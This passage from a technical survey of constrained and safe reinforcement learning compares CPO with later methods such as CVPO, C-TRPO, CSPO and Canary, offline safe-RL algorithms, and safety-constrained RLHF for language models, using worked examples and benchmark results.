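Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a circle but has to stay within a strip much narrower than the circle. For the simplest robot, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip extends 2.5 to either side of the centre. There are no walls, so the robot learns about the boundary only through a cost of 1 for each step outside it. In Gather, a robot earns 10 points for each green apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb.

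"Constrained Policy Optimization" trained a point-shaped robot and a four-legged one on two tasks, Gather and Circle, and a humanoid on Circle only. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 for the point robot in Gather to 10 for the two larger robots in Circle. Each result was an average over 5 runs for the point robot and 10 for the others.

The main comparison was with the Lagrangian method described in the previous section. Achiam and colleagues also ran TRPO without any cost limit, which confirmed that the limits mattered, because the behaviour that earned the most reward broke the limit in every task.

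CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five cases, and almost exactly to it with the point robot. The Lagrangian method usually ended with a policy that met the limit, but it often overshot or overcorrected during training. When the four-legged robot was learning the Circle task, the cost stayed near the limit until about the 350th update. Then the robot learned to run, and the cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust.

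One possible remedy is to start with a high multiplier. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 with the point robot, which kept the cost under the limit but could reduce the reward substantially. They also argue that this would not have solved the running robot's problem, because the agent can still discover a new behaviour that requires a higher multiplier after the multiplier has come down.

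Fixed penalties did worse than CPO, which found a suitable penalty weight by itself. The researchers ran TRPO with weights of 1, 5 and 50. For the four-legged robot in Circle, a weight of 1 led to a policy with very high costs, while with a weight of 5 the policy never learned to earn any reward.

These results support CPO's way of setting the multiplier, but the conditions suited it. In the main comparison, the researchers plotted the shaped cost, which includes the safety margin, for every task except the point robot's version of Gather. They measured the true cost and found that this margin made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error. The curves are also averages over several runs, so a run above the limit and a run below it can cancel out.

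The batches were also large, especially for the point robot. Its Circle episodes lasted 50 to 65 steps, and each update used 50,000 steps, so CPO estimated the cost from at least 750 episodes. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 20, the standard error would be about 0.7 instead of 4.5. This may partly explain why CPO followed the limit so exactly in the simplest tasks.

### Safety Gym and CVPO

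Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO again in 2019, in Safety Gym, and it did much worse. Achiam was also an author of the original CPO paper, so the result is hard to dismiss as a rival's unfair test. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) cites the study as evidence that CPO's approximations lead to high constraint costs in practice. Belouadah and colleagues cite it for a related finding, that simpler methods that use only gradients can match or beat methods like CPO.

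Differences between the tasks may explain part of the change. In Circle the boundary is in the same place in every episode, while Safety Gym scatters its hazards at random, so the robot has to learn a general rule for avoiding them. Safety Gym's episodes are also much longer than those of the point robot in 2017, so a batch of the same size contains fewer of them.

Liu and colleagues responded with an algorithm called CVPO, which avoids approximating the constrained problem in the network's parameters. CVPO first works out what the new action probabilities should be, without asking whether a network can produce them. The solution reweights the current policy:

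q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a))/η)

Here Q_r and Q_c are the predictions of the reward and cost critics, λ is the weight on cost, and η controls how far q departs from π. CVPO finds λ and η by solving a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one.

Suppose the current policy is equally likely to choose a fast route, with a predicted reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or a slow route, with a reward of 1 and no cost. With η = 1 and no weight on cost (λ = 0), q takes the fast route 73% of the time. This falls to 50% with λ = 1 and 27% with λ = 2. CVPO then trains the policy network to imitate q, again within a trust region.

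Liu and colleagues report that CVPO satisfies constraints better than their baselines and is up to 1,000 times more sample-efficient than on-policy methods such as CPO. They measure sample efficiency by both the amount of data and the number of constraint violations needed to reach a given reward. Some of the advantage must come from reusing data, since CVPO's critics learn from stored experience, so the figure does not isolate the effect of CPO's approximations.

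The proof that CVPO's first stage finds the best q assumes that some policy inside the trust region already meets the limit, so CVPO too must start from a safe or nearly safe policy. Errors in the critics also make the solution worse, and the network may not imitate q perfectly.

Another objection to CPO's poor record comes from the developers of FSRL, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, who say that a widely used implementation of CPO was flawed. If they are right, some published scores reflect mistakes in the code. Such mistakes are easy to make because each CPO update has so many parts. Results from newer code are therefore a better guide to the method.

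### C-TRPO and the current benchmarks

*Embedding Safety into RL* (2025) compares CPO with nine other algorithms, including its own, C-TRPO, on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks, a simulated animal, humanoid or hopping robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for moving too fast. In the other four, a robot has to navigate without entering unsafe states. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps, with five runs per task.

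C-TRPO changes how the size of a step is measured by adding a term to the KL divergence that depends on the gap m between the current cost and the limit. If an update is predicted to raise the cost by a small amount A, the extra term is about A²/(2m), multiplied by an adjustable weight. The same increase in cost therefore uses up more of the trust region as the gap shrinks. This steers updates away from the limit gradually as the cost approaches it, whereas CPO adjusts a step for the limit only when the step would cross it.

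C-TRPO also differs from CPO in how it recovers from a violation. It reduces the cost to 80% of the limit before it resumes optimizing reward. In the paper's experiments, adding this rule to CPO helped, but C-TRPO without the rule still had fewer violations during training than CPO with it, so the rule alone doesn't explain C-TRPO's improvement over CPO.

Belouadah and colleagues (2026) reran both algorithms when they tested CSPO, which adds a temporary penalty whenever the policy exceeds the limit. They used the OmniSafe library for the existing methods and tested on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with 10 million steps and five runs. The table gives reward, then cost, for five tasks that appear in both papers, with a cost limit of 25.

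| Task | CPO, *Embedding Safety into RL* | C-TRPO, same paper | CPO, Belouadah and colleagues | C-TRPO, same paper | CSPO, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,107 / 25.1 | 3,099 / 18.8 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,570 / 16.2 | 5,513 / 12.2 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1,696 / 25.7 | 1,669 / 20.4 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
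| PointGoal | 20.4 / 28.2 | 20.9 / 29.6 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| CarButton | 1.1 / 33.5 | 1.0 / 36.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 0.70 / 23.4 |

The two papers report fairly similar results for CPO. It stays comfortably under the limit on Humanoid and ends somewhat above it on the navigation tasks, by about 2 or 3 on PointGoal and 8 on CarButton. A flaw in one older implementation could explain this pattern only if OmniSafe had a similar flaw. The excess is also about what one would expect from an algorithm that targets the limit exactly using noisy estimates. Each batch in the CSPO comparison contained only about 20 episodes, since each update used 20,000 steps and episodes lasted 1,000 steps.

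*Embedding Safety into RL* also reports the cost regret, which adds up the excess cost over all updates. Updates below the limit do not compensate for those above it. If the limit is 25 and three successive policies have costs of 30, 20 and 27, the regret is 5 + 0 + 2 = 7. C-TRPO had much lower regret than CPO on several of the speed-limit tasks, including Ant (244 against 1,324) and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner (105 against 1,142). On PointGoal and CarButton, the two methods had almost the same regret, and C-TRPO's final costs were slightly higher than CPO's. The paper describes C-TRPO as safe at the end of training, which is true of the average across tasks but not of every task.

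CPO also looks better on regret than it did in the Safety Gym study. Its regret was lower than that of the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO on all eight tasks. On PointGoal, for example, CPO's regret was about 2,530, compared with 5,140 for PPO-Lagrangian and 4,090 for TRPO-Lagrangian. This agrees with the 2017 finding that a fresh multiplier causes fewer violations during training than a stored one, even if the final policy is slightly over the limit.

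Like CVPO, FOCOPS (2020) first finds ideal action probabilities and then trains a network toward them, but it learns on-policy and uses a stored multiplier. It avoids CPO's computationally demanding calculations with the matrix H. In the same comparison, its regret was higher than CPO's on seven of the eight tasks and practically equal on the other. Belouadah and colleagues found that FOCOPS's final cost was about 31 on both PointGoal and CarGoal, a similar task with a car-like robot, compared with about 27 for CPO.

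### How much better CSPO is

CSPO kept its average cost under 25 on all nine tasks, and its results on the navigation tasks are the strongest evidence that CPO's excess cost there is avoidable. On PointGoal, CSPO earned slightly more reward than CPO at a lower cost. On PointButton, where the robot has to press the correct button, CSPO earned a reward of 10.2 against CPO's 7.0, and both methods had costs at or just under the limit.

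The comparison favours CSPO in one respect, because its main setting, the strength of the temporary penalty, was adjusted to the type of task (0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for the speed-limit tasks). Belouadah and colleagues also tested a rule that sets the strength automatically from the size of the violation. It controlled costs about as well, but did not consistently improve the reward.

CSPO does not earn the most reward on every task. On HalfCheetah it earned about 2,010, while FOCOPS earned 2,870 and C-TRPO 2,750, both within the limit. CSPO also continued to break the limit during training. On PointGoal, Belouadah and colleagues counted an average of 66 violations per run for CSPO, 112 for Lagrangian PPO and 215 for FOCOPS. After a violation, CSPO took about 3 rounds of training to get back under the limit, compared with 7 for Lagrangian PPO and 21 for FOCOPS. The researchers did not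 report recovery times for CPO, so it is unclear whether CSPO's temporary penalty works faster than CPO's recovery step.

### Limiting rare, costly episodes

All the scores so far concern average cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, first released in January 2026, keeps CPO's trust region and recovery steps but constrains the probability that an episode exceeds the cost limit instead of the average cost. Its main tests allow at most 2% of episodes to exceed the limit.

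Estimating such a small probability directly is difficult, because a batch of 50 episodes would contain only one violation on average. The method, called Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode costs instead. Cantelli's inequality says that, whatever the distribution, the probability of exceeding the mean by λ or more is at most

σ²/(σ² + λ²).

To bring this down to 2%, the mean cost has to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the mean cost could be at most 30.

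CPO needs a quantity that adds up step by step, and the variance of an episode's total cost does not do so directly. Canary addresses this by including a running total of the cost in the state. Suppose an episode has costs of 1 and then 2, without discounting. The first step contributes 1² = 1 to the squared total. The second contributes 2² = 4, plus twice the product of the running total and the new cost, which is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. These contributions add up to 9, the square of the total cost of 3. Canary can then estimate the average squared total in the same way that CPO estimates ordinary costs, and use it to estimate the variance.

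The paper reports tests of Canary and CPO with 30 runs on each of three tasks: an ant robot with a limited battery, a version of PointGoal, and a small grid with icy squares. CPO normally limits average cost, which does not control the probability of a costly episode. For this test, it therefore received a cost of 1 for each episode over the cost limit and 0 for all others, so that its average cost equaled the share of episodes over the limit.

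| Task | Episodes over the limit, CPO | Episodes over the limit, Canary | Reward, CPO | Reward, Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with battery | 3.0% | 0.2% | 203 | 81 |
| PointGoal | 6.0% | 1.1% | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| Icy grid | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0.96 | 0.67 |

CPO missed the 2% target on all three tasks, and only 7% of its runs met it even on the icy grid. Canary met the target in every run with the ant and in 87% of runs on the other two tasks, but its reward was less than half of CPO's on the first two tasks. The test also gave CPO an unusually sparse cost signal, so it is weak evidence of how well CPO controls an average cost.

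Canary's success depended on the large margin in Cantelli's inequality. In every run with the ant and on PointGoal, the policy failed to satisfy Canary's own constraint, which required the mean cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. It was typically about 6 below for the ant and 5 for PointGoal. The policies still met the 2% target because the inequality covers much worse distributions than the ones that occurred. A less cautious formula would have been risky, since assuming normally distributed costs would have underestimated the probability of a violation by a factor of about 2 million for the ant.

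Canary has a worst-case bound modelled on Proposition 2, with the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)². The experiments did not discount costs, which corresponds to γ = 1, so the formula gives no finite bound for them.

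## Staying close to the last policy or to the data

CPO and most safe offline methods limit two things: the cost of the new policy and how far it may move. They measure the movement from different starting points. At each update, CPO solves

maximize L(π′) subject to L_C(π′) ≤ d and D̄_KL(π′‖π) ≤ δ,

where π is the current policy. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, write the usual offline problem as

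maximize J(π′) subject to J_C(π′) ≤ d and D(π′‖π_β) ≤ δ_β,

where D is a divergence such as the KL divergence and π_β is the behaviour policy. After each CPO update, the new policy becomes the current one, and the trust region moves with it. The behaviour policy never changes, because the dataset is fixed, so an offline method measures its ten-thousandth update from the same place as its first.

### What each limit protects against

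CPO's trust region limits the error from judging a new policy by the states the current one visited. Unfamiliar actions are less of a problem for CPO, because the robot took every action in the batch while following the current policy, and the batch records the results. If an update goes wrong, the next batch, collected with the new policy, contains evidence of the mistake.

Offline methods get no such evidence, so their distance limit mainly guards against the critics' errors on out-of-distribution actions. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two constraints and describes how hard they are to set well. Constraints that are too tight keep the policy from using actions that might earn more reward, while constraints that are too loose may let it choose out-of-distribution actions and break the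 cost limit.

Neither distance limit makes a policy safe by itself. If the current policy or the policy that collected the data is unsafe, a new policy that stays close to it will be nearly as unsafe.

### A hundred small steps

Suppose a robot's policy draws its steering angle from a bell curve, and training moves the centre of the curve but leaves its standard deviation σ unchanged. The KL divergence between two such policies is

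(distance between the centres)² / (2σ²).

A divergence of 0.01 lets the centre move by 0.14σ. If CPO takes 100 steps of this size in the same direction, the centre ends up 14σ from its starting point. Because the divergence grows with the square of the distance, the final policy's divergence from the original is 100, although the divergences of the separate steps add up to only 1. The original policy would almost never choose an angle typical of the final one.

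CPO can move this far because it collects new data after every step. An offline method with a limit of 0.01 would keep the policy's centre within 0.14σ of the behaviour policy's, even after a million updates. To reach CPO's final policy, it would need a limit of 100. With a limit that loose, the policy would depend on the critic's estimates for angles that aren't in the data.

### An example with two actions

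A problem with one state and two actions shows how the two limits affect safety. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.2. Action B has a reward of 3 and a cost of either 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its expected cost is 1. A safe policy must have an expected cost of at most 0.5. A policy that chooses B with probability p has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.8p, so the best safe policy has p = 0.375 and an expected reward of 1.75.

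The dataset contains 1,000 uses of A and 2 of B. By chance, both uses of B had zero cost, which happens one time in four when B is used twice. Based on this data, B appears to earn more reward than A at zero cost.

| Policy | Share of B | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe policy | 0.375 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Trust the data completely | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| KL divergence from the data at most 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.22 | 1.06 |
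| KL divergence from the data at most 2 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 1.86 |

An algorithm that treats the data as accurate always chooses B and incurs twice the permitted cost. A KL limit of 0.05 prevents this despite the wrong cost estimate, but the policy earns barely more than A alone. Looser limits allow more reward, but the policy breaks the cost limit once the divergence exceeds about 1.67, where the share of B is 0.375. The designer could not determine this point from the dataset.

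CPO could start from the same behaviour policy and take 1,000 actions before each update. Its first batch might also contain two uses of B that happened to have zero cost. With δ = 0.01, the first update could raise the share of B only to about 1.1%. The next batch would then contain about 11 uses of B, and the chance that all of them have zero cost is 1 in 2,048. CPO would soon have a good estimate of B's cost, and it could reach a share of 0.375 after about ten updates. By then it would have used B roughly 1,400 times at an average cost of 1. Every policy along the way would have met the limit on average, but if each unit of cost is one injury, B alone would have caused about 1,400 injuries.

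Now suppose that the behaviour policy chose B 90% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.92, and that the data give accurate costs for both actions. With a KL limit of 0.05, the safest policy within the limit still chooses B 79% of the time and costs 0.83. Any KL limit below about 0.82 excludes every safe policy, however well the algorithm estimates the costs. A limit of 1 would work for both datasets, but a designer could not have known this from the first one.

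CPO could move away from this behaviour policy in about nine updates, but it would exceed the cost limit while collecting the data for each one.

### Running CPO on a fixed dataset

To use CPO with a fixed dataset, an engineer would usually start with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate the recorded actions. The cloned policy then serves as CPO's current policy and the dataset as its batch. If the cloning is accurate, the dataset is sufficient for the first update. The recorded states match the cloned policy's state distribution, the average recorded cost is the policy's true cost apart from sampling error, and the engineer can estimate the advantages from the recorded trajectories. The trust region keeps the new policy near the behaviour policy, so the first update is a behaviour-regularized step with a cost limit.

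Achiam and colleagues "presume to have samples from" the current policy's state distribution, but at the second update there are none. The dataset also contains no measurement of the new policy's cost, and a critic trained on another policy's data has to estimate the new policy's advantages.

In the two-action example, the first update would again raise B's share to about 1.1%, but no new uses of B would be recorded, so every later update would rely on the same two lucky outcomes. By the tenth update, B's share would be about 44% and the policy would break the limit. By the twentieth, the share would be over 95%, even though each update would obey the trust region. When the share reached 37%, CPO's probability ratios would give each recorded use of B the weight of 186 ordinary samples.

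### Extending the bounds to older data

Researchers have extended the bounds behind CPO to data that the current policy did not collect. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2022), in *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse*, prove that any reference policy π_ref can supply the data:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · E[(π′(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) · A^π(s, a)] − 2γε/(1 − γ)² · E[D_TV(π′, π_ref)]

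The states and actions in both averages come from π_ref. When π_ref is the current policy, this is the bound that Achiam and colleagues proved. Otherwise, the penalty depends on how far the new policy is from the one that produced the data.

Queeney and colleagues use this result to reuse data from several recent policies. Older data come from policies farther from the current one, so each update has to be smaller to keep the same worst-case risk. If a batch draws equally on the last three policies, the permitted step is half the usual size. But the algorithm can update twice as often, after every 1,024 new samples instead of 2,048, so it covers the same total distance. Each update also uses 3,072 samples instead of 2,048. In their experiments on 28 simulated control tasks, reusing data often improved performance. According to their theory, it is best to go back only three or four policies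 for the batch sizes in those experiments.

The same bound is more restrictive with a fixed dataset, because the reference is then the behaviour policy at every update and the penalty depends on the total distance from it. To keep the risk at the level of a single online update, the policy could never move farther from the behaviour policy than one ordinary update would take it. Even this limit is enough only if the advantage estimates for the current policy are accurate, and accurate estimates are hard to obtain from old data.

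Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, BPPO, applies PPO's method to a fixed dataset. PPO uses clipping instead of an explicit trust region. Once the ratio of new to old probability for an action leaves a narrow range around 1, pushing it further doesn't improve the objective. BPPO starts from a cloned behaviour policy, improves it with clipped updates, and replaces the old policy whenever the new one performs better.

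BPPO's theory includes a bound for these later updates, with penalties for the mismatch between the dataset and the cloned policy and for the distance between the current policy and the clone. Zhuang and colleagues treat both penalties as constants because the choice of the next policy does not affect them, and they conclude that a fixed dataset can keep improving the policy. Treating the penalties as constants is reasonable when choosing a single update, but the distance from the clone can grow from one update to the next, which weakens the guarantee.

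To keep the policy near the data, BPPO narrows the clipping range by 4% at each of the first 200 training steps. In two tests with a hopping robot, the probability ratios between the learned policy and the policy cloned from the data stayed within the original range. Without the narrowing, they could leave it. But the schedule does not guarantee that the ratios stay in range. If every step replaced the old policy and raised an action's probability as much as the clipping range allowed, the ratio for that action could still grow by a factor of tens of thousands.

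On 20 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, BPPO's scores added up to 1,253, compared with 831 for the cloned policies and 970 for the best earlier method in the comparison. BPPO also did better than a version that improved only the clone and never moved its anchor, so some freedom to leave the behaviour policy was useful. It worked best when it kept using the behaviour policy's advantages. Estimating new ones for each policy should be more accurate in theory, but the estimates from old data were apparently too unreliable.

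BPPO finds out whether a new policy is better by running it. *Uni-O4* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2023) points out that this defeats the purpose of offline learning. It explains that BPPO needs these tests because errors in its bound build up over repeated updates.

Uni-O4 replaces real test runs with an offline estimate. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, runs each candidate policy inside the model, and adds up the critic's values at each step. The candidate replaces the old policy only if its total is higher. Lei and colleagues compared these judgements with real test runs and found them about 80% accurate. If the errors were independent, five judgements would all be right only about a third of the time. The theoretical error from an imperfect model also grows roughly with the square of the number of simulated steps.

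Even so, Uni-O4 scored 1,322 on the same 20 tasks, and most of its gain over BPPO came from simulated walking and running. On six maze tasks, it totaled 448, below the 483 that Zhuang and colleagues had reported for BPPO. Lei and colleagues also tested Uni-O4 on a four-legged robot that kept falling over on a latex mattress. After offline training on 180,000 recorded steps, the robot could run on the mattress at low speed but crashed at high speed.

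None of these three methods has a cost limit, and their experiments measure only reward. An offline version of CPO would need a similar check on cost, and an error in that check could let through a policy that breaks the limit. The results are therefore encouraging about taking several careful steps away from the data, but they provide little evidence about whether those steps would be safe.

### "Constrained" and "safe" without a cost

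The names of these methods can be confusing. *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, CPED, that has no cost function. Its constraint requires the policy to choose actions that were sufficiently likely under the behaviour policy. The paper calls the set of such actions the "safe region", meaning that the critic's predictions are trustworthy there. Driving through a hazard zone would be "safe" in this sense if the data contained enough examples of it.

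CPED estimates the probability density of the recorded actions with a generative model, then excludes actions whose density is below a threshold. This differs from a KL limit. In the dataset where B makes up 90% of the actions, a threshold of 5% would allow a policy that always chooses A, even though its KL divergence from the data is 2.3. Zhang and colleagues argue that limits on the distance between policies are often too cautious because they can exclude good actions that the critic could evaluate accurately.

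The choice of threshold is still important. CPED uses the average likelihood in each training batch as its threshold. In the same dataset, this would exclude A, the lower-cost action, because it is much rarer than B. This may not matter for CPED's own purpose, since its experiments measure only reward. On nine locomotion tasks from D4RL, its scores totaled 792, compared with 773 for the best competing method.

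Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, likewise use "policy constraint" for methods that keep a policy close to the data. They describe offline learning as maximizing reward minus a penalty that depends on the ratio π(a|s)/π_β(a|s). This penalty does not measure harm. Readers therefore have to check the formula to see whether a paper with "constrained" in its title limits cost, distance from the data, or both.

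### Using both anchors in language models

Developers of language models often use a moving and a fixed anchor together. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses to prompts, and a separate reward model scores them. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds the next token, a word or part of a word.

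*Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a cost limit. Human raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. Raters agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. A stored Lagrange multiplier then balances the two scores, as in the Lagrangian methods described earlier.

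*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the objective as

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where x is a prompt, y is a response, r and c are the reward and cost scores, and τ is the cost limit. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning began. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it.

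The reference policy is a fixed anchor. The optimizer, usually PPO, adds a moving one, which is the policy that generated the latest responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which follows Safe RLHF's training procedure apart from the multiplier, describes both. A KL term for each token penalizes the model's total distance from the reference, while clipping keeps each update small by limiting how much each token's probability can change relative to the moving anchor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also describes the reference policy as a trust region, which is accurate but can obscure the fact that this region does not move.

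The fixed anchor is useful in RLHF even though the language model, like a policy trained with CPO, keeps producing fresh data. Reward and cost models, rather than people, score the new responses. These models learned from a limited set of human comparisons, so their scores may be badly wrong if the language model starts to write very unusual text, much as an offline critic's values can be wrong for out-of-distribution actions.

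The effect of the fixed anchor is easy to calculate in theory. For a given multiplier λ, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β).

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) derives a solution of this kind for problems with several rewards and limits. The solution resembles the reweighting in CVPO, except that CVPO starts from the current policy at each update. With β = 0.1, a response that is a million times less likely than another under the reference needs a combined score about 1.4 higher to become equally likely. A neural network can only approximate this solution, so training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier.

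Researchers have since changed most parts of this design. Certifiable Safe RLHF replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and replaces the limit on average cost with a requirement that holds with high probability. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

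Some recent methods keep the new policy close only to the last policy. *QUATRO* (2026) has no cost limit but enforces an explicit KL limit for each prompt, measured from the policy that generated the latest responses. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies that take images and language as input, with a limit on safety cost. Its objective includes a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, but the researchers set its weight to zero in their experiments and relied on clipping alone. Without that penalty, many small updates could take the policy far from where it began.

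Staying close to the last policy or to the data cannot correct a wrong cost signal. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images, with limits of 10% on harmful answers and 10% on refusals of harmless requests. The training method was GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt instead of learning a critic. An automatic scorer estimated that the model was refusing 18% of harmless requests, but the true rate was 2%. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising even though the model was already under the limit, which also pushed the model away from refusing harmful requests.

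Han found a second problem in the way GRPO scales rewards. For a harmful prompt, the penalized reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer is harmful. Standard GRPO divides the differences between rewards by the rewards' standard deviation. Both are proportional to 1 + λ, so the multiplier λ cancels out of these updates. Han corrected the scorer's estimates using a set of labelled answers and changed the scaling so that λ affected the updates. On 1,037 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers was 4.8% with both corrections, 7.6% with only the scaling corrected, and 8.9% for standard GRPO without limits.

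## Offline methods that penalize cost and unfamiliar actions

CPO can correct a wrong cost prediction with its next batch of data, but an offline method depends on its cost critic throughout training. Most offline methods therefore penalize out-of-distribution actions as well as predicted cost. They differ in how they combine the two penalties, and many newer ones are attempts to fix an earlier combination that worked badly.

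### Why errors in cost do more damage than errors in reward

A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, but a cost critic also has to estimate the actual values accurately, because the algorithm compares them with a fixed limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a main reason why offline policies tend to be either unsafe or overcautious. If a reward critic overestimates every policy by 3, the best policy still has the highest score. But if a cost critic underestimates every policy by 3 and the limit is 25, a policy with a true cost of 27 has an estimated cost of 24, and the algorithm accepts it. If the critic overestimates costs by 3, the algorithm rejects a policy with a true cost of 23, which might have earned much more reward.

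The comparison is slightly too favorable to reward critics, because their errors usually differ from action to action and can change the ranking, as can those of cost critics. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that even errors that average zero lead to underestimates once an algorithm searches for low predicted costs. If ten actions all have a true cost of 27 and the critic's estimate for each is independently off by +3 or −3 with equal probability, the chance that at least one appears to cost 24 is over 99.9%.

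A Lagrange multiplier can magnify such errors. If the critic estimates that every available policy is over the cost limit, the multiplier keeps rising, and if it estimates that they are all under the limit, the cost penalty disappears. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) gives an example from BallCircle, a version of the Circle task with a ball-shaped robot. An offline method ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, compared with about 0.65 for a related online method. Differences between the algorithms may explain part of the gap, but with a weight of 1,500 on cost, reward has almost no influence on the policy.

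### The first method for a fixed dataset

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) was the first paper to pose the problem of learning under cost limits from a fixed dataset, or batch. It describes CPO as not directly comparable because CPO focuses on exploring safely online.

Their algorithm treats the Lagrangian as a game in which one side chooses the policy and the other chooses the multiplier. Each round begins with fitted Q-iteration, which finds a good policy for the current multiplier λ. It repeatedly trains a network to predict

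r − λc + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

for every recorded step. (Le and colleagues minimize a main cost instead of maximizing a reward, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.) The algorithm then estimates the new policy's cost with a method that the paper introduces, fitted Q-evaluation. This trains another network on the target

c + γQ_c(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the action that the new policy would take next. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the multiplier rises for the next round. With several limits, the algorithm shifts weight toward the ones that the policy violates, and the multipliers can never add up to more than a preset cap.

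The result is a mixture of the policies from all rounds. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy at random and follows it to the end. If one policy has an average cost of 10 and another has an average cost of 40, an equal mixture of the two meets a limit of 25 on average, although half of the episodes come from a policy that exceeds the limit.

Le and colleagues prove that the mixture approximately meets its limits if the data cover everything that any policy might do. A coefficient β measures this coverage. If the behaviour policy takes every action with probability above 1/M, and no policy reaches any state more than L times as often as it appears in the data, then β is at most LM. If some policy can reach a state and action that the data never contain, β is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Even with good coverage, the bound multiplies the critic's error by √β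 and by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)^1.5, which is 1,000 for γ = 0.99.

The experiments met the coverage condition fairly well. In the first, an agent crossed an 8 × 8 grid of ice with holes in it. The data were 5,000 trajectories from a policy that took the shortest path but sometimes moved at random. The limit on the chance of falling into a hole was 0.1, about three quarters of that policy's rate. The learned policy stayed within the limit and did as well on the main objective as an online method trained without the limit.

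The second experiment was a car racing game with images as states and 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake as actions. The dataset had about 94,000 steps. The limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane were each 75% of the level of a driver trained online without limits. The mixture broke the braking limit in the first few rounds, then met both limits while driving about as well as the online driver. In this game, fitted Q-evaluation estimated costs far more accurately than three established methods.

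Robots with continuous joint movements are harder because no dataset contains every possible torque in every state. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the algorithm to three simulated robots, and it diverged on all of them. They attribute this to large errors in the values of out-of-distribution actions. The algorithm does not protect against such errors because it never penalizes distance from the data.

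### BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian

A natural remedy is to take an offline algorithm that already stays near the data and add a cost multiplier. Xu and colleagues built two such methods for comparison. BCQ-Lagrangian (BCQ-Lag) starts from BCQ, a 2019 algorithm by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup. BCQ trains a generative model to produce actions like the recorded ones, and a second network adds a small adjustment to each. Ordinary BCQ chooses the adjustment to increase the predicted reward Q_r. The Lagrangian version instead increases

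Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a).

Because every action starts as an imitation and the adjustment is small, the policy cannot move far from the data however large λ becomes.

BEAR-Lagrangian (BEAR-Lag) extends BEAR, which Kumar and colleagues also published in 2019. It lets the policy choose any action but penalizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. To compute the MMD, the algorithm draws samples of both and applies a similarity function that is high for similar actions and low for different ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first sample plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two. It is zero when the distributions match. The policy then maximizes

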